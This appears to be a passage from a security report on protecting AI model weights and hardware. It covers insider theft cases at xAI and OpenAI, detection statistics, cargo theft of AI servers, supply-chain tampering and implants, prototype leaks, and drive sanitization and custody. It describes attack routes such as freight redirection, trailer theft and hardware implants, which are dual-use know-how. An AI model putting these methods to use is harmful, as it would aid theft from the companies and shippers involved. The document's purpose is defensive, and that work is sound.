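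In August 2025, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage three days before resigning, then renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying. xAI found the transfer 17 days later in a routine review of its security logs, and alleged that Li admitted taking files when confronted. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI as a precaution while the lawsuit continued, but made no finding against him.

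Departures are an obvious time to monitor employees more closely. In a layoff, the company chooses the date, so Intel could have removed the engineer's access to sensitive files before telling him. Resignations are harder because an employee can copy everything before giving notice, as xAI says its employee did. The security team then has to review several weeks or months of earlier activity, which is possible only if the company has kept the logs.

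### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On October 13, 2026, US authorities announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in a conference room used by executives. Someone had plugged it into a USB port behind the room's television.

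Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reports that an OpenAI team that looks for such devices found the recorder on September 30 during a sweep of the room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before that, although he was not authorized to enter it. Prosecutors also allege that he returned on October 5 and checked behind the television, and that around the same time he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room.

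Forlini considers the October 5 visit evidence of a continued breakdown in security. That may be unfair to OpenAI, which had already contacted the FBI and timed the employee's dismissal to avoid disrupting the investigation. OpenAI restricted his access to systems and parts of the office before dismissing him on October 9, but it is unclear whether it did so before or after the visit. The investigators may also have wanted to see who would return for the device.

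OpenAI said it had so far seen no sign that Alfozan had improperly opened or taken any weights, source code or customer data, according to Forlini. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI flatly denied any such material had left, which is stronger than what the company wrote. OpenAI made the statement on the day the case became public, while the investigation was ongoing.

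Senior officials presented the arrest as a national security matter, but the complaint does not accuse Alfozan of spying. In October, prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors did not say whether they thought he wanted to help a foreign government or his own business, and they warned that more charges might follow. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and Judge Alex Tse denied him bail, calling him a flight risk.

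Tse changed his mind on November 24 and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing a CNBC report, quotes a motion in which defense lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. No court has found that Alfozan did what prosecutors allege.

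A voice recorder could capture a company's training techniques, though not its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such techniques can leak through conversations and visible screens. A recorder might also pick up executives discussing unreleased chips or where the company keeps its models.

Luck may partly explain the two-day delay. If a company sweeps a room every 30 days and people plant devices at random times, a device records for an average of 15 days before a sweep finds it. OpenAI either sweeps this room much more often or happened to sweep it soon after the device was planted.

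### How the companies found out

The table gives the first known clue in each case and a control that was in place but did not prevent the theft or leak. Where the status is a charge or a lawsuit, the details are allegations.

| Case | Status | First clue | Delay after the first known act | Control that did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Leak confirmed | Public post | At most about a week | Approval of each researcher |
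| Mistral | Leak confirmed | Public post | Unknown | Access for selected customers only |
| Ding, Google | Convicted in 2026 | Upload from China | About 19 months | Logs of file transfers |
| TSMC | Charged in 2025 | Company monitoring | Up to about two years | Confidentiality rules |
| Google phone chips | Charged in 2026 | Security software | Unclear | Signed statement |
| Intel | Sued in 2025 | Company monitoring | Unclear | Block on external drives |
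| xAI | Sued in 2025 | Routine log review | 17 days | Monitoring of work laptops |
| OpenAI | Charged in 2026 | Sweep for devices | About two days | Restricted room, cameras |

Computer monitoring provided the first clue in five of the six employee cases, and a physical search in the sixth. Chance still mattered in Ding's case, because the upload that Google detected led only to a signed statement, and news of his investor presentation prompted the full search.

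No case in the table began with a tip from a colleague. Companies may leave such tips out of public documents to protect the person who reported the theft, so this isn't strong evidence that colleagues don't notice theft. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may not have known what Ding was doing in China, but the favor helped hide his absence.

Three of the controls in the table (Google's transfer logs, xAI's laptop monitoring and OpenAI's cameras) recorded what people did but did not prevent it. Ding and Li worked with confidential material as part of their jobs, and someone who is allowed to open a file can usually find a way to copy its contents. The signed statements were even weaker controls, because someone who has stolen files has a strong reason to sign. Google would have learned more if it had searched Ding's past activity on the day it questioned him.

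### Why warnings are hard to act on

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives' meetings. These queries look suspicious in hindsight, but they may have been hard to recognize as a warning at the time because thousands of office workers look up rooms and calendars every day.

Suppose that a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is stealing secrets, and that its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. These numbers are illustrative. The software would flag about 50 honest employees, so the chance that any one flagged person is the thief is:

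0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 50) ≈ 2%

An investigator who clears 50 innocent colleagues in a row will probably be less thorough with the next one, which could explain why a company accepts a plausible excuse and a signature. False alarms are also a reason to limit who can reach the weights. If only 50 people have access and one of them is a thief, the same software has only about a 39% chance of flagging at least one honest person, and the chance that a flagged person is the thief rises to about 65%.

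The software can also miss thefts that create no unusual network traffic, such as when someone removes a drive from a server or a contractor sells retired drives instead of destroying them. Cameras, drive counts and exit searches can help detect these thefts, but like logs, they are useful only if someone checks the results.

### Thefts that never reach a court

Court cases overrepresent thieves who leave records, because prosecutors need evidence. All but one of the employee cases above involved files on a monitored computer at some point, which may reflect where companies look as much as how insiders steal. The typical delay before discovery is probably longer than the table suggests, because a theft that takes ten years to discover can't yet appear among cases from the 2020s.

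Many discovered thefts don't reach a court. A company may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, since a trial draws attention to the security failure and can expose details of the secret. A suspect may leave the country before anyone acts. Governments may keep some cases classified, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats.

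Several of these cases have alleged links to China, Iran or Saudi Arabia, but this does not show that foreign employees steal more often, because US authorities prioritize cases that might involve foreign governments. Thefts that benefit American competitors are more likely to end in private lawsuits or settlements. A company that monitored only its foreign staff would also miss thefts by Americans, such as an engineer who needs money.

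Little is known about how well companies guard model weights against their own staff. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing weights against insiders and crime syndicates, while others have made no public security commitments. These commitments don't show whether the controls would catch anyone.

A company can get a rough idea of what it misses by staging thefts. It asks trusted employees to try to remove harmless marked files and counts how many attempts its security team notices. The estimated number of real thefts is then:

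estimated thefts = thefts detected ÷ share of staged thefts detected

If the team catches 6 of 20 staged thefts, or 30%, and has detected three real ones over the same period, the estimated total is ten real thefts, seven of them undetected. With only 20 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%, which would put the total between roughly 6 and 25. The estimate will be too low if real thieves are more careful than the testers or use methods that the company did not think to test.

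The formula gives zero for a company that has never caught anyone, whatever its detection rate. But if three thefts had occurred, each with a 30% chance of detection, the company would have a 34% chance of missing all of them.

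## Theft, leaks and tampering in the hardware supply chain

Hardware can also go missing before the buyer installs it. Thieves want new servers for their resale value, and because the drives are still empty, the buyer mostly loses money and time. A missing prototype, however, can reveal an unannounced design. The worst case for model weights may be a server that arrives on time after someone has altered it in transit.

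### How much cargo thieves take

The most widely quoted figures come from CargoNet, a business of the insurance data company Verisk that collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) reports that estimated losses rose 60% from 2024, although the number of incidents hardly changed. The quarterly figures below come from Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) and *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026), and from two news reports on the third quarter, Guthrie's *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026).

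| Period | Incidents | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,607 | About $454 million |
| 2025 | 3,594 | $725 million |
| January–March 2026 | 767 | $132 million |
| April–June 2026 | 677 | $305 million |
| July–September 2026 | 547 | $230 million |

The figures for the three quarters of 2026 add up to $666 million, but Claims Journal gives $718.9 million for the same nine months, presumably because some victims report late. Late reports may also explain why *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives 3,854 incidents for 2024. That number makes incidents appear to have fallen in 2025, whereas Verisk compared each year's count as of January 12 of the following year.

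Verisk's total for 2025 matches a simple multiplication:

2,646 confirmed thefts × $273,990 average value ≈ $725 million

The average seems to come only from thefts with a known value, so the $725 million total assumes that the other thefts were worth as much on average. Verisk (2025) had recorded about $318 million in stolen cargo by November 18, 2025. At that pace, recorded losses would have reached about $360 million by the end of December, so roughly half of the total is extrapolation. The total is too high if victims are more likely to state a value when they have lost something expensive. A few very large thefts also pull the average up, as Verisk warned about the second quarter of 2026.

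Claims Journal reports that only 46 of the 547 incidents in the third quarter, or 8%, were electronics thefts, and only 20 involved computers and accessories. Overhaul, a freight-monitoring company, told Rogelberg that electronics made up 22% of thefts in 2025. The two companies collect their own reports and may define electronics differently, and both sell protection against cargo theft.

Data center equipment's share of cargo theft is probably much larger by value. Nineteen of the third-quarter thefts were worth $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier, and many of those involved electronics or data center materials. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an estimate that over $100 million in AI data center components has been stolen since June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* traces that figure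 to NBC. If CargoNet's quarterly losses are spread evenly over the months, all cargo theft between June and October came to about $400 million, so data center equipment would account for about a quarter. This estimate is very rough because the two figures come from different sources.

Overhaul has tracked more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment, according to Rogelberg. It found that the number of such thefts had risen by 34% since 2024 and their total value by more than 110%, so the average theft is now worth over 50% more. Totals like these depend heavily on a few cases. Tom's Hardware mentions a single theft in Reno in 2026 that cost $38 million.

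### Three kinds of theft in 2026

On August 29, 2026, a truck collected six pallets of NVIDIA hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. The truck appeared to belong to a food transport company, according to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026). It drove south, stopping several times for hours, before investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County. The victim went to the police 15 days after the pickup. Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, notes that police have not confirmed the shipment's value, owner, carrier or exact contents, or whether the driver was an impostor.

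Two other cases were more violent, if they happened as described. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) relays a freight security consultant's account to WIRED of two trucks traveling from Silicon Valley to Southern California, each followed by a private escort car. In each case, another vehicle hit the escort car, the truck kept going, and neither the driver nor the equipment has been found. WIRED could not verify the incidents, though two other people in the industry had heard of such attacks. All three suspect the truck drivers may have been involved, which would make these partly insider thefts.

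Thieves also steal networking equipment. In April 2026, thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical transceiver cables, which carry data between machines as light, and 96 network switch modules on the way from Mississippi to Texas. In June, the California Highway Patrol recovered eight pallets of switches, worth $550,000, that Celestica had built for Meta, according to TechSpot.

### What the owner loses

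Olaf Groth, a business professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that a "chip" costing about $550,000 sells for around double that abroad. He presumably meant a whole server. At that price, $11.4 million would buy about 20 servers, a tiny part of a site with 100,000 accelerators. (Smuggling of released chips past export controls is a different problem, and it mostly doesn't depend on cargo theft.)

Rogelberg reports Verisk's view that the disruption from a theft may cost several times the value of the stolen goods. Losing cheap parts can do the most harm, because expensive ones can't be used without them. The 34,560 cables were probably enough to connect several thousand accelerators, and an operator that can't replace them quickly can't use the affected servers for training.

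Stealing a shipment of products already on sale reveals nothing new about their design. Meta's switches are a less clear case, since a company that orders custom equipment may never sell it. But Meta has published many of its own network designs, and the thieves probably wanted copper and chips to sell.

Thieves could also steal weights by accident. Verisk expected organized groups to target storage drives in 2026, and a pallet of used drives on its way to a repair center looks much like a pallet of new ones. An operator that ships failed drives without wiping them could lose weights to cargo thieves even if its repair firm is honest.

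### How prototypes get around

A chipmaker has to send prototypes to other companies before launch. Board makers need working chips to design the boards around them, server makers have to test power and cooling, software developers have to adapt their programs, and large customers want to measure performance before they order. The chipmaker usually sends several generations of engineering samples as it fixes faults, and near the end it sends qualification samples that are almost identical to the final product.

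Manufacturers normally lend samples under a confidentiality agreement. Intel, for example, says its samples remain its property and are not for sale. Samples have still appeared on auction sites for many years, especially those of ordinary processors, which buyers like because they are cheap and often work in a normal motherboard. A sample can reach the market when a test laboratory clears its shelves, a partner closes or an employee takes one home. Anyone who finds it later may not know it was on loan.

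*Intel's long-lost data center prototype 'Arctic Sound' Xe-HP multi-tile GPU surfaces* (Nasir, 2026) reports on an engineering sample of a cancelled Intel data center processor with 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory. The sample surfaced much too late to help a competitor. Intel had shown the design publicly in 2020 and dropped it the next year, and each accelerator in a DGX B300 has about nine times as much memory. The sample is still evidence that a prototype can survive for years after its maker stops needing it. This is likely to happen with cancelled projects, because the people who would have asked for the samples back have moved to other work.

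There seems to be no well-documented public case of an outsider obtaining a working, unreleased AI accelerator from a leading maker. The confirmed leaks of accelerator secrets involve documents that employees took. The lack of hardware cases may be because accelerators are harder to lose and harder to use than desktop chips. Fewer partners receive them, and many need a special board, a lot of power, liquid cooling and drivers that only the maker has. But a competitor or intelligence service that obtained one would keep quiet about it, as with lost weights.

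### What an examiner can learn from a sample

Locking a chip with a password or key does not prevent someone from examining its physical structure. An examiner can x-ray the package, then cut it open and photograph the circuits under an electron microscope. The images can reveal the manufacturing process and how much of the chip's area the designers gave to arithmetic, memory and communication. The examination destroys the sample and, for a modern chip, requires a specialist laboratory.

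The remaining protections are electronic. With secure boot, permanent code in the chip checks the firmware's digital signature and runs only firmware that the maker has signed. The maker stores the key for this check, or a fingerprint of the key, in fuses, which are tiny elements that can be set once and never changed back. Other fuses close the debug ports that engineers use to watch the chip's internal state.

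| Method | What it can reveal | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection and x-rays | Number of chips, amount of memory, connections | Nothing once the sample is gone |
| Microscopy of the opened chip | Circuit layout, manufacturing process | Nothing, though it is slow and costly |
| Reading the firmware's storage chip | Features, settings, possible flaws | Encrypted firmware |
| Running test programs | Speed, power use | Withholding firmware or drivers |
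| Connecting to a debug port | Internal state, possibly keys | Fuses that close the port |

Signing firmware stops an examiner from running an altered version, but anyone can still read the firmware unless the maker encrypts it. The maker can also leave the firmware off the sample and load it only at the partner's site, so that no one can measure the sample's speed before then. Another option is to issue firmware that expires.

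Protections are often weakest when the design is most secret. Engineers may leave secure boot off and debug ports open in early samples so that they can find faults and change the firmware every day. But early samples may also run slowly or with parts switched off, so a competitor who measured one could badly underestimate the final product.

### Documented and disputed tampering

The best evidence of tampering in transit is a 2010 article from an internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency. In it, a manager described how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged them and sent them on. One implant first made contact several months later. A photograph with the article showed people opening a Cisco box. Edward Snowden leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014.

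An attacker can also become the supplier. Israeli intelligence set up companies to supply Hezbollah with the thousands of pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024. The aim was to kill and injure people rather than collect data, but checking every seal on the boxes would not have revealed anything wrong.

A Bloomberg Businessweek story from October 2018 is much less certain. Citing anonymous sources, it reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to motherboards made for the server company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in unusual detail. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and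 published a longer version in 2021.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards in eight years. Because so many companies had a reason to look, this is strong evidence against the story as told, but much weaker evidence against the method. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 of equipment to add a cheap chip to a Cisco firewall and gained administrator access to it. The difficult part for an attacker is getting a few hours alone with the right machine, which fits the view of RAND's experts that amateurs would struggle with this kind of attack.

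Cargo thieves have already shown that they can get those hours by posing as carriers and redirecting shipments. The truck in the Oakland case made several long stops. If it had gone on to Fort Worth, the recipient might have recorded only a late delivery. CargoNet's figures cannot include such a case, because nobody reports a theft when all the boxes arrive.

### From a tampered server to the weights

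An implant has to survive installation, when the operator may replace the firmware, and then reach something useful. The management controller is an attractive place for an implant because it has its own network connection and runs whenever the server has power. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank study that drew on 21 experts, raises the same concern about cables, cooling and power systems, which attackers could alter before installation. An operator that inspects its servers carefully may still overlook parts such as pump controllers.

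An implant also has to send the stolen data out, and IAPS lists three routes: the main network, the separate network that administrators use, and covert channels. At one megabit per second, which might pass unnoticed on a busy connection, sending Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take about 144 days. Sending a password would take less than a second. Tampering is therefore more likely to help an attacker gain access in another way than to extract the whole model by itself.

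IAPS recommends identifying which data center components come from China and moving their production to more trusted places. That would reduce the risk of tampering at the factory and remove a means of economic pressure. It would not stop someone from opening a parcel in transit, and the equipment in the 2010 photograph carried an American company's name. The study also notes that products from elsewhere may be vulnerable.

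### Stopping theft on the road

Many expensive thefts start in email. Verisk describes criminals who take over an account at a freight company, look for valuable shipments and change the delivery details while posing as a trusted partner. Claims Journal reports that fictitious pickups, in which thieves obtain a load by deception, have risen from 18% to roughly 25% of incidents. Verisk expected thieves to misdirect loads that had already gone to a legitimate carrier, which checking the carrier's license before booking would not prevent.

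A shipper can call a known number before accepting any change, and the warehouse can compare the driver and the license plate with the booking. Servers worth millions often go without these easy checks because they travel as ordinary dry freight. Thieves also steal trailers outright. In July 2025, cameras at a Reno warehouse recorded people driving away at night with a trailer holding about $15 million in Apple products and semiconductors, according to FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada*. A loaded trailer should not be left overnight where a truck can hitch up to it.

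Satellite tracking helps protect shipments, but thieves can block the signal or send a false one. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, began studying the problem as criminal cases accumulated. They note that international gangs already use false signals to steal loaded trucks. Trackers that are hidden inside pallets and use mobile networks as well as satellites are harder to fool than a tracker on the trailer. For tracking to help, someone also has to respond when a truck stops for hours.

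### Checking what arrives

Serial numbers let the recipient check whether anything is missing or has been swapped. They don't reveal a carefully installed implant, because the altered server still has the right number. The two lists being compared must also use the same numbers, and the lists Morgan Stanley used to account for its destroyed drives did not.

Seals and tamper-evident tape make secret access slower and riskier. A seal works better if the sender transmits its number and a photograph of it separately, so that a thief can't simply replace it, and someone at the other end checks the seal against them. An intact seal is weak evidence that a state hasn't opened a package, since the NSA's staff resealed packages well enough for the recipients to use the equipment. After the photograph of the NSA's operation came out, Cisco shipped some equipment for sensitive customers to addresses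 with no visible connection to those customers, so that an interceptor would not know which box to open.

The strongest routine checks are electronic. The manufacturer signs a list of a server's components at the factory, and the buyer's software compares it with the components detected on arrival. Attestation adds a signed measurement of the firmware, which the buyer can compare with the manufacturer's published values. Together, these checks can catch a swapped network card or altered firmware on every server, at little cost per machine. They will usually miss an added chip that sends no identifying information, and any tampering done before the factory signed the list.

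An operator could find such a chip by opening servers and comparing their boards with a reference picture, but only in the servers it opens. A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has about 12,500 servers. If an attacker has altered one and the operator inspects 125 at random, the chance of inspecting the altered one is 1%. It makes more sense to inspect the servers that run the most sensitive jobs and any that arrived late or by an unexpected route. The operator should also inspect or scrap stolen equipment that police recover, such as Meta's switches.

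### Getting samples back

A loan agreement gives a chipmaker the right to demand a sample back and to sue over a leak. It deters partners who want future samples, but it does not bind a stranger who bought the chip at a liquidation sale, and suing a competitor in another country may be hopeless.

Loan agreements work only if the maker keeps a list of who has each sample and when it is due back. If a maker lends out 1,000 samples and recovers 99%, ten are still missing, and a competitor needs only one. The maker should therefore try hardest to recover the last ten while the design is still secret. A unique mark on each sample lets the maker trace a leaked photograph to the borrower, unless the photographer covers the mark.

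The maker also has to destroy the chips in returned samples and record their numbers, because snapping a board in half leaves the processor intact for microscopy. When a product is cancelled, the maker needs to do the same with its samples that day, while there is still a project manager who knows where they are.

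## Sanitization, destruction and custody of retired equipment

An operator has little control over a server in transit, but a retired server starts out in the operator's own building. Before it leaves, the operator has to make its data unrecoverable and confirm that this was done for every drive. Most of the standards focus on making data unrecoverable, but the losses at Morgan Stanley and the hospitals came mainly from failing to confirm it for every drive.

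### Clear, purge and destroy

The usual reference is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), also known as SP 800-88 Revision 2. It is meant for unclassified data in US federal agencies, and companies may follow it voluntarily. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), who wrote it, define three grades of sanitization:

| Grade | What it involves | Whom it should stop | Is the drive reusable? |
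|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting or resetting everything the user can address | Someone using the drive's normal connection | Yes |
| Purge | Erasing all user data, usually with a command built into the drive | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Usually |
| Destroy | Physically ruining the device | A state-of-the-art laboratory | No |

The sanitization grade depends on what someone could still recover, so a ruined drive doesn't necessarily count as destroyed. Chandramouli and Hibbard's July 2025 draft gives the example of shooting a hole through a drive, which can leave parts of it readable in a laboratory.

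Clearing is too weak for an SSD that has held weights, because it can miss the spare capacity where old copies survive, so the remaining options are purging and destroying. *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide by Connolly for Blancco, reports that NIST advises destroying devices with highly sensitive data if they are leaving the organization, and accepts purging if they are staying. Blancco sells wiping software, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the case for destruction. A company has to decide how sensitive its weights are. The top federal category covers data whose disclosure could do severe or catastrophic harm, which fits a leading model much better than an old one.

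The 2014 version of NIST 800-88 gave instructions for each type of device. NIST removed the instructions because they go out of date, and now refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, the NSA's specifications or another standard that their own organization has approved. A contractor's promise to wipe drives "to NIST 800-88" therefore no longer identifies a technique, and the customer has to ask which command the contractor will use on each drive.

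Revision 2 also discourages overwriting a disk many times, a practice from an old military standard, because the extra passes add very little protection. According to Connolly, it no longer counts degaussing as a way to destroy a disk. It adds a discussion of whether to trust the manufacturer's erase command, which is sensible because one drive in the laboratory tests reported a successful erase when all its data was still there.

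### Rules for flash drives and shredding

NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (Policy Manual 9-12, 2026) is much stricter. It covers the agency's own storage devices, including those with top secret data, and treats a sanitized device as one that no longer works. A US defense checklist, STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), warns that overwriting a hard drive cannot declassify it.

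IEEE 2883, from the engineering association IEEE, supplies the technical detail that NIST removed. It matches techniques to types of device, and SNIA lists a companion document, IEEE 2883.1, on choosing among them. The three compare like this:

| | NIST Revision 2 | IEEE 2883 | NSA manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working flash drive | Purge or destroy, depending on sensitivity | Purge or destroy | Disintegrate in an approved machine, or burn above 500°C |
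| Cryptographic erase | Accepted as a purge | Accepted as a purge | Not listed |
| Shredding | Only for the least sensitive data | Not accepted as destruction | For hard disks after degaussing; flash needs a machine approved for it |

Shredding has lost favor because each fragment can now hold so much data. Current flash chips store very roughly 15 gigabits per square millimeter, so a fragment 2 mm on a side could contain about 7.5 GB. Reading a fragment with its wiring cut would be extremely difficult, so the more practical danger is that a shredder built for hard disks may cut pieces large enough to leave a whole memory chip intact. The 2 mm particle size in the NSA manual applies to magnetic tape. The manual gives no size for flash and relies instead on the agency's lists of approved machines.

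The manual also counts ordinary DRAM as sanitized after an hour without power, including power from backup batteries. The memory in AI accelerators is a kind of DRAM, so an accelerator unplugged for that long poses little risk of leaking weights, even by the NSA's standards. Burning is currently the only method the manual approves for hard disks that use heat-assisted recording, as some models made since 2020 do. These disks can look just like others, so an operator that keeps checkpoints on hard disks has to read the labels.

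Few AI companies need to follow rules for top secret data. Verity Systems, which makes data destruction machines, notes that NSA-led guidance on AI data refers to NIST's guidelines for retired storage. But the NSA manual is useful to a company trying to stop the most capable states, because it indicates what one of those states considers necessary to protect its own secrets.

### Disposal in the AI security standards

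Standards written for AI companies add little to government requirements on disposal. RAND's 2024 benchmarks introduce disposal at SL3, through a general government standard. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes no control for wiping or destroying storage. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, and the full version is supposed to build on government baselines that already require sanitization. The omission therefore doesn't mean that the drafters considered sanitization unimportant.

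The draft would still affect disposal because it would require at least two authorized people to be present in areas that hold weights, and a constant escort there for anyone without the highest internal clearance. These rules would apply to a contractor who came to destroy drives.

Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated networks that hold weights. Transfers above the limit would have to go on encrypted drives. The limit is a strong defense against theft over a network, but it creates more drives holding whole models, which the company must track and eventually destroy.

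### Erasing the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erase is the fastest form of purge. On a self-encrypting drive, it works like this:

1. The drive generates a random media key and uses it to encrypt everything it stores.
2. If the owner sets a lock, the drive encrypts the media key with a second key that depends on the owner's unlock secret.
3. On the erase command, the drive overwrites the media key, or the second key that protects it.
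4. The encrypted data stays on the chips, but nobody can decrypt it.

This takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive is. BitRaser, another seller of wiping software, reports that NIST requires encryption with a strength of at least 128 bits. Someone trying a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all:

2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ per second ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds

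Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data, fails if data was on the drive before encryption began, as on Morgan Stanley's branch servers. A properly designed self-encrypting drive avoids this by encrypting from first use. The method also fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup. Chandramouli and Hibbard are wary of using it alone with software encryption, which often stores its keys on the drive where other software can reach them.

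The hardest condition to check is that the drive destroyed the key, since encrypted data looks random whether or not the key survives. An operator can write a known pattern, erase the drive and read it again. If the pattern comes back, the erase failed. If it doesn't, the drive has stopped using the old key, but a copy might remain in its memory.

The rest depends on the manufacturer, and Chandramouli and Hibbard list ten things to ask it about. One is what happens if the memory that holds the key is faulty. In their sample answer, from an invented manufacturer, the drive tries to overwrite the faulty location, then continues, and reports success if nothing else goes wrong. A careful buyer would want to know whether the old key could still be read after that.

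According to Connolly, Revision 2 adds a warning that quantum computers or other advances might one day make cryptographic erase insufficient for data that stays sensitive for a long time. The risk matters less for weights, which usually lose their commercial value within months. Many drives also use 256-bit keys, which should leave a wide margin against known quantum attacks.

### Where to keep the unlock secret

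Cryptographic erase protects only drives that receive the command. A stolen or lost drive never does, so its safety depends on the lock.

A self-encrypting drive with no lock set encrypts everything it writes, but decrypts it for any computer the drive is plugged into. With a lock set, the drive needs the unlock secret each time it powers up, so the protection depends on where the operator keeps that secret. The table assumes that the lock itself has no flaws.

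| Unlock secret | Thief has the drive | Thief has the whole server |
|---|---|---|
| None | Readable | Readable |
| On the server's unencrypted boot drive | Protected | Readable |
| In a security chip on the motherboard | Protected | Depends on whether the server unlocks itself at startup |
| On a separate key server | Protected | Protected if the thief can't reach the key server |

The separate key server is the best option for a large operator. A server that loses power cannot unlock its drives until it contacts the key server, and the operator can block that request. The operator has to protect and back up the key server, because losing it could lock thousands of machines out of their data.

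Those backups appear to conflict with cryptographic erase, which requires that no copy of the key survives. Operators can avoid the conflict by backing up only the unlock secret and never letting the media key leave the drive. Once the drive destroys its media key, the backed-up secret can no longer unlock the data. If the drive destroys only the second key, the backup may be enough to recreate it, so the operator has to delete the backup too. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore tell buyers to ask which of the two keys the erase command destroys.

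### From the rack to the certificate

A sound procedure starts when the server arrives, with the operator listing every part that can keep data without power, including the boot drives, the management controller and the network cards. Manufacturers can supply a "statement of volatility", which lists the memory in a product that keeps its contents without power. If the operator records the serial numbers before installation, it doesn't have to rely on the recycler's list later.

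When retiring a server, staff erase the drives while they are still in the rack, so a drive later stolen from a trolley or storeroom is much less of a problem. Erasing in place also makes it easier to record the results automatically, since the server holds a record of which drives it contains. Staff then check each drive's status and error log and set aside any with a reported problem. They also reset the management controller and revoke the credentials it held.

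Two people should handle retired drives together, each able to tell whether the other is doing the job properly. *MP-6 Media Sanitization*, a copy of a NIST control, describes an optional rule that requires two technically qualified people to carry out the sanitization. Two people can still conspire, so rotating the pairs helps.

Destroying drives on site, in front of the operator's own staff, is safest because nobody can take them on the way to the shredder. In Japan, a recycler's employee sold government drives, which Blancco cites as a failure of the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held each device. On-site destruction can still fail, for instance if the shredder is set to the wrong particle size, so someone has to inspect the fragments. The NSA manual also recommends destroying devices in bulk and mixing the debris, which makes it harder to find all the pieces of one drive.

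Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend finishing with a certificate for each device that records its maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how someone checked the result, where the device went next and who signed for it. They also point out that unless the company records when devices enter and leave service, the certificates can't show whether every drive was sanitized.

The operator can check for missing drives with a simple subtraction:

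missing = installed − in service − in storage − certified

Suppose a site installed 100,000 drives and has 82,000 in service, 2,990 in locked storage and certificates for another 15,000, which leaves ten missing. The total can also balance when a drive is missing if another is counted twice, so the company has to match individual serial numbers. Checking every week, rather than at the end of a project, gives the company a chance to find a missing drive before someone sells it.

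A disposal contractor, also called an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, should give the customer enough records to trace what happened to the equipment. *NIST 800-88 Rev. 2 Changed the Rules*, by the ITAD firm HOBI, lists device logs, custody logs, certificates and evidence of where the recycled material went. Private companies have to follow the NIST guidelines only if a contract or another rule says so, so HOBI overstates when it writes that the new revision requires corporate clients to audit their contractors more aggressively. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wrote its sanitization standard for suppliers as well as staff. An AI company can use its contracts to hold suppliers to its own standard and to require its approval for any subcontractor.

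### Failed drives and warranties

Failed drives that no longer respond to an erase command need a separate rule. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a device exchanged under warranty as out of the organization's control. A drive sent for repair counts as controlled only if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of its data.

Keeping failed drives costs little compared with the value of the data they may hold. For illustration, if 1% of a site's 100,000 cache drives fail each year and each costs $1,000 to replace, the operator pays $1 million a year for replacements. The servers containing the drives would cost about $7 billion at $550,000 each. Some server makers also sell a warranty option that lets customers keep failed drives and still get replacements.

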